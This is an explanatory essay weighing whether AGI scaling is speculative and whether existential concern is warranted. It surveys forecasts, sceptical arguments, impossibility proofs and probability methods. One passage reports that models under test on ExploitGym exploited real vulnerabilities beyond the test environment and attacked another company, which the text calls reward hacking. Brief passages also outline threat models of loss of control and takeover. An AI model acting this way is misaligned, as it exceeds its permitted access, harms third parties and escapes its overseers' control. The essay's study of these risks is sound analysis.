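# Is the scalability of AGI speculative, and does it still warrant concern as an existential threat?

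## What it means for AGI to scale, and the argument from uncertainty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human can do. Many of the largest AI organisations are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that success would endanger humanity's survival. Their fear depends on the unproven forecast that AI will keep improving until it matches people, and will then go well past them. Critics call this forecast speculative. Others agree that it is, but argue that a possible catastrophe of this size deserves attention before anyone can prove it is coming.

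### AGI, superintelligence and existential threat

Definitions of AGI differ in how demanding they are. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the early literature, required performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires only roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that present models already exceed humans in many respects but are not yet general enough to count as AGI.

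Superintelligence is AI more capable than large organisations of humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, which puts it well beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the gap by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

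An existential threat is something that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's prospects, for instance by leaving people with no control over their future and no way to regain it. This is a much stricter standard than the one for a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a catastrophic risk as one of serious worldwide damage, which could include ten million or more deaths. A war or a pandemic could do that much harm to a civilisation that later recovers.

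### What "AGI will scale" can mean

People who say that AGI will scale may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

They may mean that present methods will reach human level once developers add enough computing power, data and better algorithms. The usual measure of this growth is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

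How much ability would increase depends on how it scales with effective compute. If each further step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues allow for either outcome, or anything in between.

A different claim is that human-level AI can go far beyond human level through more copies, higher speed, larger models or self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as a separate step that needs its own argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides the case for superintelligence into an equivalence premise (there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human), an extension premise (AI more intelligent than any human will follow) and an amplification premise (AI as far beyond the cleverest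 human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow that). All three are conditional on "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop.

The remaining claim is that progress accelerates once AI does AI research. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress happen in months or less. Chalmers recounts a simple version. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of their machines with every two years of work, and that human-level AI takes over the designing. After two years the AI runs twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling, as Chalmers says, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn any such curve into an S-curve. Nobody knows at what level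 growth would start to slow.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Present methods might reach human level and stall there, or they might fall short and AGI might still be built another way. In 2010 Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends and thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, partly because engineers might emulate a human brain in detail. Proof that today's methods will stall would therefore delay the danger but not remove it.

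Sceptics may also accept the direction of change that enthusiasts predict but dispute the timetable. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. If that is right, there is more time to prepare, but the arguments do not justify dropping the subject.

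### From Turing to 2026

Alan Turing raised this worry before any machine existed that could justify it. In a May 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he conceded that nobody knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and compared the task to writing about family life on Mars from a desert island. He was still inclined to believe that someone would find such a program, and warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do, a danger he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

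The lasting version of this idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. He was hopeful, and held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

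Two early predictions have failed. By Chalmers's account, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, predicted a singularity (another name for the intelligence explosion) by 2021. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

Discussion of AGI risk stayed mostly outside universities for decades. By 2015 there were enough proposals for Sotala and Yampolskiy to survey, ranging from regulation to ways of confining an AGI. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's history of the field describes it as maturing from pure speculation into an academic discipline. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn still called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), but they assumed its arrival in order to ask what policy would then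 require.

Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that over the last decade human-level AGI had gone from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. This is evidence that these organisations intend to build AGI and are spending money on it, but weaker evidence that their methods will work. Genewein and colleagues also work for one of the companies pursuing it.

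### What "speculative" can mean

"Speculative", in its plainest sense, means unproven, and neither evidence nor theory establishes that AI will scale to AGI. People on every side of the debate can accept this. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) start from the same point in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, arguing that no one can give a precise roadmap to AGI. They go further by concluding that, since the expectation of AGI soon is "pure speculation", any rational estimate of the probability of doom should be vanishingly small.

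By that point "speculative" has come to mean improbable. That is a claim about odds and needs its own support, such as a record of how often technologies without a roadmap have failed to arrive. Chalmers didn't mean improbable when he called the 2010 discussion "necessarily speculative", since he put the chance of human-level AI this century at better than even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about threats that are hard to conceive of, noting that viruses were once hard to conceive of and biological warfare is now a real risk. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) finds an ambiguity in a video clip where Hattiangadi makes a similar skeptical argument. The conclusion might be that the probability of AI smarter than humans by 2030 is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever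 its probability. Häggström rejects both conclusions, which call for different replies.

A third meaning is that nobody can responsibly assign a probability. Genewein and colleagues come close to this when they warn that, under exponential growth, margins of error widen so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. Some informed people still give estimates. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. The two researchers' confidence does not make their estimates well founded. But anyone who holds that no estimate is possible cannot also claim that the probability is minuscule.

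From here on, "speculative" means unproven and nothing more.

### The argument from uncertainty

The argument grants that scaling is speculative in this sense and tries to reach a practical conclusion anyway. Its steps are these:

1. Nobody has shown that AI will scale to AGI and beyond, and nobody has ruled it out.
2. If AI does scale that far, the result could be an existential threat.
3. Work done early could reduce the danger.
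4. By the time anyone can prove that AI scales, it may be too late to do that work.
5. So the possibility warrants attention now.

Chalmers argues that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion is a good reason to think about what forms it might take and whether people can influence the outcome.

The argument from uncertainty needs some positive reason to treat scaling as a realistic possibility, because a great many imaginary disasters can't be ruled out either. Turing recognized this problem in 1951. He noted that pigs or rats might in theory supersede humanity, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived beside both for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. He thought thinking machines were a much closer danger. The growth of effective compute is one possible reason to take scaling seriously, but its strength depends on the evidence about scaling.

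Capability alone is not a threat, so the second step also requires misaligned goals (aims that differ from what the designers intended), misuse or loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the direct inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction. It holds that a serious case must specify the pathway, how people deploy the system, and why safeguards and the remaining chances of recovery would all fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe all three kinds of failure. Owners could use AGI to develop new weapons or take political power. A powerful system could cause extinction without hostility, merely by being indifferent to human survival. Or people could gradually hand over decisions until replacing the machines became impractical. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI is thus the probability that AI scales multiplied by the probability that,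 if it does, one of these failures becomes irreversible. Someone who thinks scaling is nearly certain may still think the product is small.

It is hard to know in advance whether early work would help. Chalmers argues that this difficulty is a reason to begin, since nobody can make a reasoned judgement about the value of such thinking without first doing a good deal of it. The argument is persuasive for a modest amount of thinking, but it would be a poor defence of a large programme that had run for years without producing results.

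Häggström observes that trial and error has served humanity well because someone always survived the failed experiment and could improve the design. An unaligned superintelligence might leave no one to learn from the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem with waiting for proof, which it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

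### Attention, money and restriction

"Warrants attention" can mean at least four things, in rising order of cost: study the possibility, monitor AI for signs of it, spend heavily on reducing the danger, or restrict AI development. A rough test comes from expected value, the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. An action passes if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI, *r* the share of that probability which the action removes, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of the action.

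Studying the risk from AGI takes few enough resources that even weak premises can justify it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argues that a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. A critic who thinks the chance is far below 1% might want fewer people working on the problem, but still some.

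Genewein and colleagues recommend quantitatively tracking how far AI has automated AI research and where the bottlenecks lie. They call this "a relatively modest measure" that could greatly improve forecasts. Sceptics also have reason to support it, because the same indicators would show a plateau.

Heavy spending needs firmer premises, because *r* can no longer be a guess and someone has to show that the money improves safety. Such spending also competes with other causes. Some critics would rather discuss environmental catastrophe or the internet, and Chalmers replies that a topic can be important even if another is more important. That reply is enough to justify a hundred people thinking about the problem. It is less convincing as a defense of a budget large enough to take money from climate policy, since Hattiangadi and colleagues regard climate change as an existential risk in its own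 right.

Restricting development is the hardest response to justify, and the possibility that AI will scale is not enough on its own. Defenders of restrictions must also show that the systems they would restrict are the ones that could become dangerous, that the rules would hold, and that the gain outweighs what people would forgo. People could forgo a great deal. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people now alive might survive only if superintelligence came soon. If AI never scales, a restriction would prevent no catastrophe but might still block useful, harmless systems.

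One way around this is to include every future generation in *L*, which may make it so large that even a tiny *p* satisfies the inequality for almost any action, including restriction. Decision theorists disagree about whether the size of the stakes can make up for missing evidence, and no fact about AI will settle that disagreement.

Responses to the argument fall into four broad camps. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold that AGI is speculation and its risk negligible, so the argument does not apply. Other critics hold that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to guide policy. Defenders of precaution answer that stakes this high justify action under uncertainty. They rely on versions of the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm, but these versions differ widely in what they require. Some forecasters, including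 Kokotajlo, regard scaling to AGI as likely, in which case the call for precaution hardly needs an argument from uncertainty.

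## The view that AGI is speculation and its risk negligible

Hattiangadi and colleagues think the danger from AGI is tiny, a view that, if correct, makes the debate about precaution unnecessary. They published their case in November 2026, two months after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns and set off a wave of warnings that AI might destroy humanity by the end of the decade. They argue that these warnings depend on the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI, and that this expectation is baseless.

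### No roadmap to AGI

Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that if anyone knew how to achieve AGI, someone would have done it already. Companies are therefore betting that AI systems will work out how. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and others forecast that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that an intelligence explosion will follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that AI progress depends on many kinds of improvement, including model architecture, hardware design, data and training environments, and that any of these could become a bottleneck. Progress could also require a conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made, for example in cognitive science. They don't accept AI's ability to write and debug code as evidence that it could make such a breakthrough. They see no reason to expect machines to know how to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how themselves.

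They are equally unimpressed by an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when the models exploited real vulnerabilities outside the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Press reports said the models had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way its designers did not intend, and point out that even a Roomba does this. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible and see no sign that more capable models would destroy humanity.

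They are right that reward hacking requires no malice, but neither do some of the catastrophe scenarios that Sotala and Yampolskiy collected. A persistent system under weak supervision is close to what many safety researchers fear. The incident is weak evidence about extinction, but rather better evidence that developers can misjudge what their models will do.

Hattiangadi and colleagues think people should worry about the climate instead of AGI. On this view, the race to AGI does serious damage even if nobody ever achieves it. They cite projections that AI will account for 3 percent of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. They say that even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18 percent before the end of the decade.

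### A myth that distracts from present harms

Some critics reject the concept of AGI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Mueller calls it an unscientific myth that rests on three fallacies. The first is that a machine could have unlimited "general" intelligence. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves. The third is that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

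The objection about unlimited intelligence has some force against the grander descriptions of superintelligence, but less against AGI, which need only match people, whose intelligence is also limited. The points about motives and power concern how dangerous AGI would be, not whether anyone will build it, so a reader could accept both and still expect AGI within a decade.

Mueller also holds that the illusion distorts and distracts digital governance, and many critics share this complaint. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages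 AI researchers attach to extinction sound scientific but have no data behind them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold but often unsubstantiated claims, with little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think this speculation gets in the way of regulating harms that already exist, such as AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. Their examples include SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made AI companies legally liable. Its critics said that such bills steer debate towards speculative threats, and the governor vetoed it.

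Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the speculation might persist without evidence. Ordinary hype about a technology fades when the product disappoints, but the promises of "deep hype" are set so far in the future that almost nobody can check them, so they can attract money and attention for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that deep hype also helps private companies present themselves as the proper guardians of humanity's future and regulation as obsolete.

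This is a good reason to distrust a company's forecasts about its own product, but it doesn't make the forecasts false. A subject can also be real even if the literature on it is badly argued. The charge of distraction is that concern about AGI takes attention from present harms, and how much that matters depends on how likely the existential risk is. If the probability is close to zero, the attention is wasted. If it is a few percent, critics have to show that diverting attention sets back work on present harms more than it benefits the future.

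Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77 percent of experts polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. People who fear AGI would probably give the same answer, which illustrates how loosely the question of whether AGI is speculative connects to the question of whether it is dangerous.

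In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written to rebut the sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) deny that safety research competes at all with work on present problems, since much of the research serves both. But regulators and researchers have limited time, so the two can still compete. The survey also includes a more practical objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that researchers can study safety on AI systems already in use. Littman's comparison was stronger in 2015 than it is now, when researchers can experiment on models that are at least plausible precursors of AGI.

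### An attempted proof that AGI is out of reach

A proof that AGI is impossible would be a far stronger argument for this view than the lack of a roadmap. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that large cases cannot be solved in practice.

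They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. They make the job as easy as they can. Ingenia has perfect data, may use any learning method that exists or ever will, and knows that a suitable program exists. The program, *A*, only has to behave like a human slightly more often than random guessing would:

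Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, provided it does not shrink too quickly as *n*, the complexity of the situations, grows. Ingenia may fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible.

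The proof that this is still too hard works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver gets samples of paired data and must tell which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some short, efficient program predicts the second item of every pair from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the samples and test whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

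van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They expect impressive systems to keep appearing, and expect rigorous tests to keep exposing them as unlike people.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, attributes the error to the proof's assumptions about data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the examples as human behaviour, but their proof lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every such source. A method that could learn human behaviour but failed on some other sources would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not rule it out.

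To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics stays the same, but the conclusion is now that no program can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, which programs have already learned to do. A similar substitution would "prove" that a program cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Real data has structure that makes learning easier. A record of human chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. Learning systems also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others, and the right bias can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable.

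These objections are convincing, but as Guerzhoy acknowledges, they do not show that AGI is feasible, since people may never find inductive biases good enough for it. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, but the theorem gives no reason to think it astronomically unlikely. Even a repaired version of the theorem would only cover AI that behaves like humans, and an AI could be dangerous without behaving like them.

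### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Hattiangadi and colleagues call the probability tiny without calculating it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) calculated one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The judges' estimates of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent. Both entrants worked in AI, Allyn-Feuer directing AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI.

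They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The right-hand column below raises the estimates for algorithms, learning speed and running cost to 95, 90 and 80 percent, to show how much a more optimistic view of the technology would change the answer.

| Step | 2023 estimate | With three inputs raised |
|---|---|---|
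| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 95% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 90% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 80% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
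| War does not derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **about 7%** |

The most pessimistic input, the 16 percent for running costs, came from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They judged the computers of 2023 about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years. Under those assumptions, AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed far less computation than a brain.

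Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a small number. They say the method could mislead if it left out alternative routes to the same result, or if the probabilities didn't account for what the earlier steps would change. But they argue that their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and that they adjusted their probabilities for a world on its way to AGI. In such a world, for example, chip factories would be built much faster than today, but the risk of war would also be greater.

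Events since 2023 have tested some of these inputs much more than others. The 60 percent for algorithms looks too low now that AI can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, though Genewein and colleagues still judge present models not general enough to be AGI. Learning speed has been only partly tested, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate covers nearly every valuable skill, including those that people learn slowly through trial and feedback. The hardware forecast used for running costs may be too cautious. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the gain over fifteen years is more than 400-fold. Rapid growth in hardware investment also suggests a figure above 46 percent for chips and power.

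Other events fit the pessimistic inputs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to act once computers could think and talk, and Hattiangadi and colleagues point to a bill from two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The estimates for war, pandemics and depression cover twenty years, so the first three years provide little evidence about them. Even if the inputs for algorithms, learning speed and running costs were raised to 100 percent, the other seven would keep the overall probability at about 10 percent.

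All these totals are for what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call transformative AGI, a demanding standard that requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and to be deployed at scale by 2043. Superhuman AI that was too expensive for most jobs would not count. They acknowledge that in some extinction scenarios a superintelligence designs a deadly virus or nanorobot just once, which makes its running cost and its usefulness for ordinary work irrelevant. Their 0.4 percent does not cover those scenarios. A war that delayed AGI from 2042 to 2050 would also count as a failure in the table but leave most of the danger in place.

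Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called AGI likely in the long run and a potential existential threat "worth worrying about today".

### From "no one knows how" to "vanishingly unlikely"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote "No one knows how to do it" beside their estimate for algorithms, but still put the probability at 60 percent because progress was promising and effort was accelerating. Hattiangadi and colleagues begin from the same premise and arrive at a vanishingly slim probability, so the premise alone does not determine the estimate.

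Nobody knows how to make an invention until shortly before someone makes it. If that ignorance alone justified a negligible probability, people should have assigned one to every invention a few years before it arrived. The probability depends on whether a known law of nature stands in the way, how many people are working on the problem, and how far partial successes have come. Machine learning also makes success depend less on knowing how to do the task. For example, programs learned to classify ImageNet pictures from examples, without anyone writing down the rules for recognising each object. This partly answers Hattiangadi and colleagues' question about how machines could find what their makers cannot.

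The lack of a roadmap counts heavily against predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 must assume that every missing idea will be found within about four years. But Hattiangadi and colleagues move from doubts about near-term AGI to a conclusion about "any rational estimate" of doom, and such an estimate can also cover the years after 2030. Their argument supports a low probability of doom this decade, but gives very little support for a low probability over the next fifty years.

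An episode from nuclear physics shows how ignorance can mislead. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Newspapers took this as final, and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) began "A theory exploded". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus would split or transform others, which would release more neutrons. Enrico Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

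Rutherford's remark was sound as a statement about the methods of 1933, and went wrong only when people read it as a forecast. He limited it to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls it perfectly reasonable in context, because he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. Szilard did not know which element would work, and the scheme in his 1934 patent application relied partly on particles nobody had found. It lacked nuclear fission, which chemists discovered at the end of 1938. A physicist would not have been foolish to set the patent aside in 1934.

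Rutherford's mistaken dismissal proves little on its own, because people remember such mistakes and forget the many dismissals that turned out to be right. Allyn-Feuer made two that were right. In 2013 he wrote that the original design for the Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in vacuum tubes, would not work, and the companies involved later abandoned its main elements. In 2016 he correctly predicted that highly automated cars would not be on sale by 2021, despite several manufacturers' promises. A few examples like these, right or wrong, are no substitute for a record of how often technologies without a roadmap have arrived.

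Fermi's own doubts are more instructive because he put a number on them. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi dismissed the idea of a chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi explained that he meant the possibility was remote, about 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote when people might die of it.

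### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose, though, that a sceptic has a careful argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt that figure. They were examining reports on whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A calculation of this kind gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may be unsound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability that matters is

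P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure of the sceptic's argument and would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if the argument failed. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 1 percent. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the sceptic's original figure a thousand times smaller would barely change the total.

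Ord and colleagues give a more cautious example of their own. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Their evidence suggests that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. An argument about future AI rests on no theory as well tested as particle physics, so 95 percent confidence in such an argument is generous.

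Ord and colleagues argue that the true probability can be much higher than an estimate close to zero, but not much lower. Correcting for possible error therefore raises very small estimates. For the same reason, it lowers estimates close to certainty, such as a 99.9 percent probability of doom.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the 20 percent used for P(X|not A) is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If it is 0.1 percent instead of 20, the total falls from about 1 percent to about one in 20,000. A high enough guess would make almost any far-fetched danger look serious. A related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, the claim of a large enough disaster could rule out almost any action. The formula cannot provide evidence that AGI is dangerous, so it would be a mistake to quote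 the 1 percent as evidence.

But the sceptic's conclusion depends on the same guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that rough expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. Leaving the second term out of the formula sets it to zero, which is itself a bold guess. For a reader with 5 percent doubt about the argument, that term stays below one in a million only if the chance of catastrophe, should the argument fail, is under one in 50,000. The sceptic would need independent arguments to defend a figure that low, such as evidence that people could reliably control AGI if someone built it.

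## The view that the risk cannot be estimated well enough to guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI, because they think nobody has good grounds for any of the numbers. They set out their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They would reject a sceptic's estimate of one in a million as readily as a worried person's 20 percent. They do not claim to have ruled out extinction, and they do not object to academics or companies forecasting it.

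### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a doubter can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for forecasts of extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a set of cases called a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes.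 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it, the main things forecasters are unsure about.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, use the human brain's computation to estimate how much AGI would need, but the comparison is shaky and doesn't address whether AGI could be controlled.

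Plentiful data is not always enough either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. If the true curve bends down even slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

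The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also note that allowing for mistakes in one's own model, as Ord and colleagues recommend, cannot remove the guesswork, because a model cannot be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong.

### Why a good track record is not enough

People often trust forecasters who have been right before, even if those forecasters can't explain their methods. But predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on. They add that a track record is very little evidence of how a forecaster handles rare events.

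Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. A common way to grade forecasters is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score.

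Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events fall below the floor, and on those F's average advantage is itself roughly ε. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore about ε², or one ten-thousandth. Individual scores vary much more than that because of luck, with a variance of about 0.1, and the noise in an average of *N* scores shrinks only with the square root of *N*. For F's advantage to show,

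√(0.1/*N*) must be much smaller than ε², so *N* is on the order of 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000.

The number rises to about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

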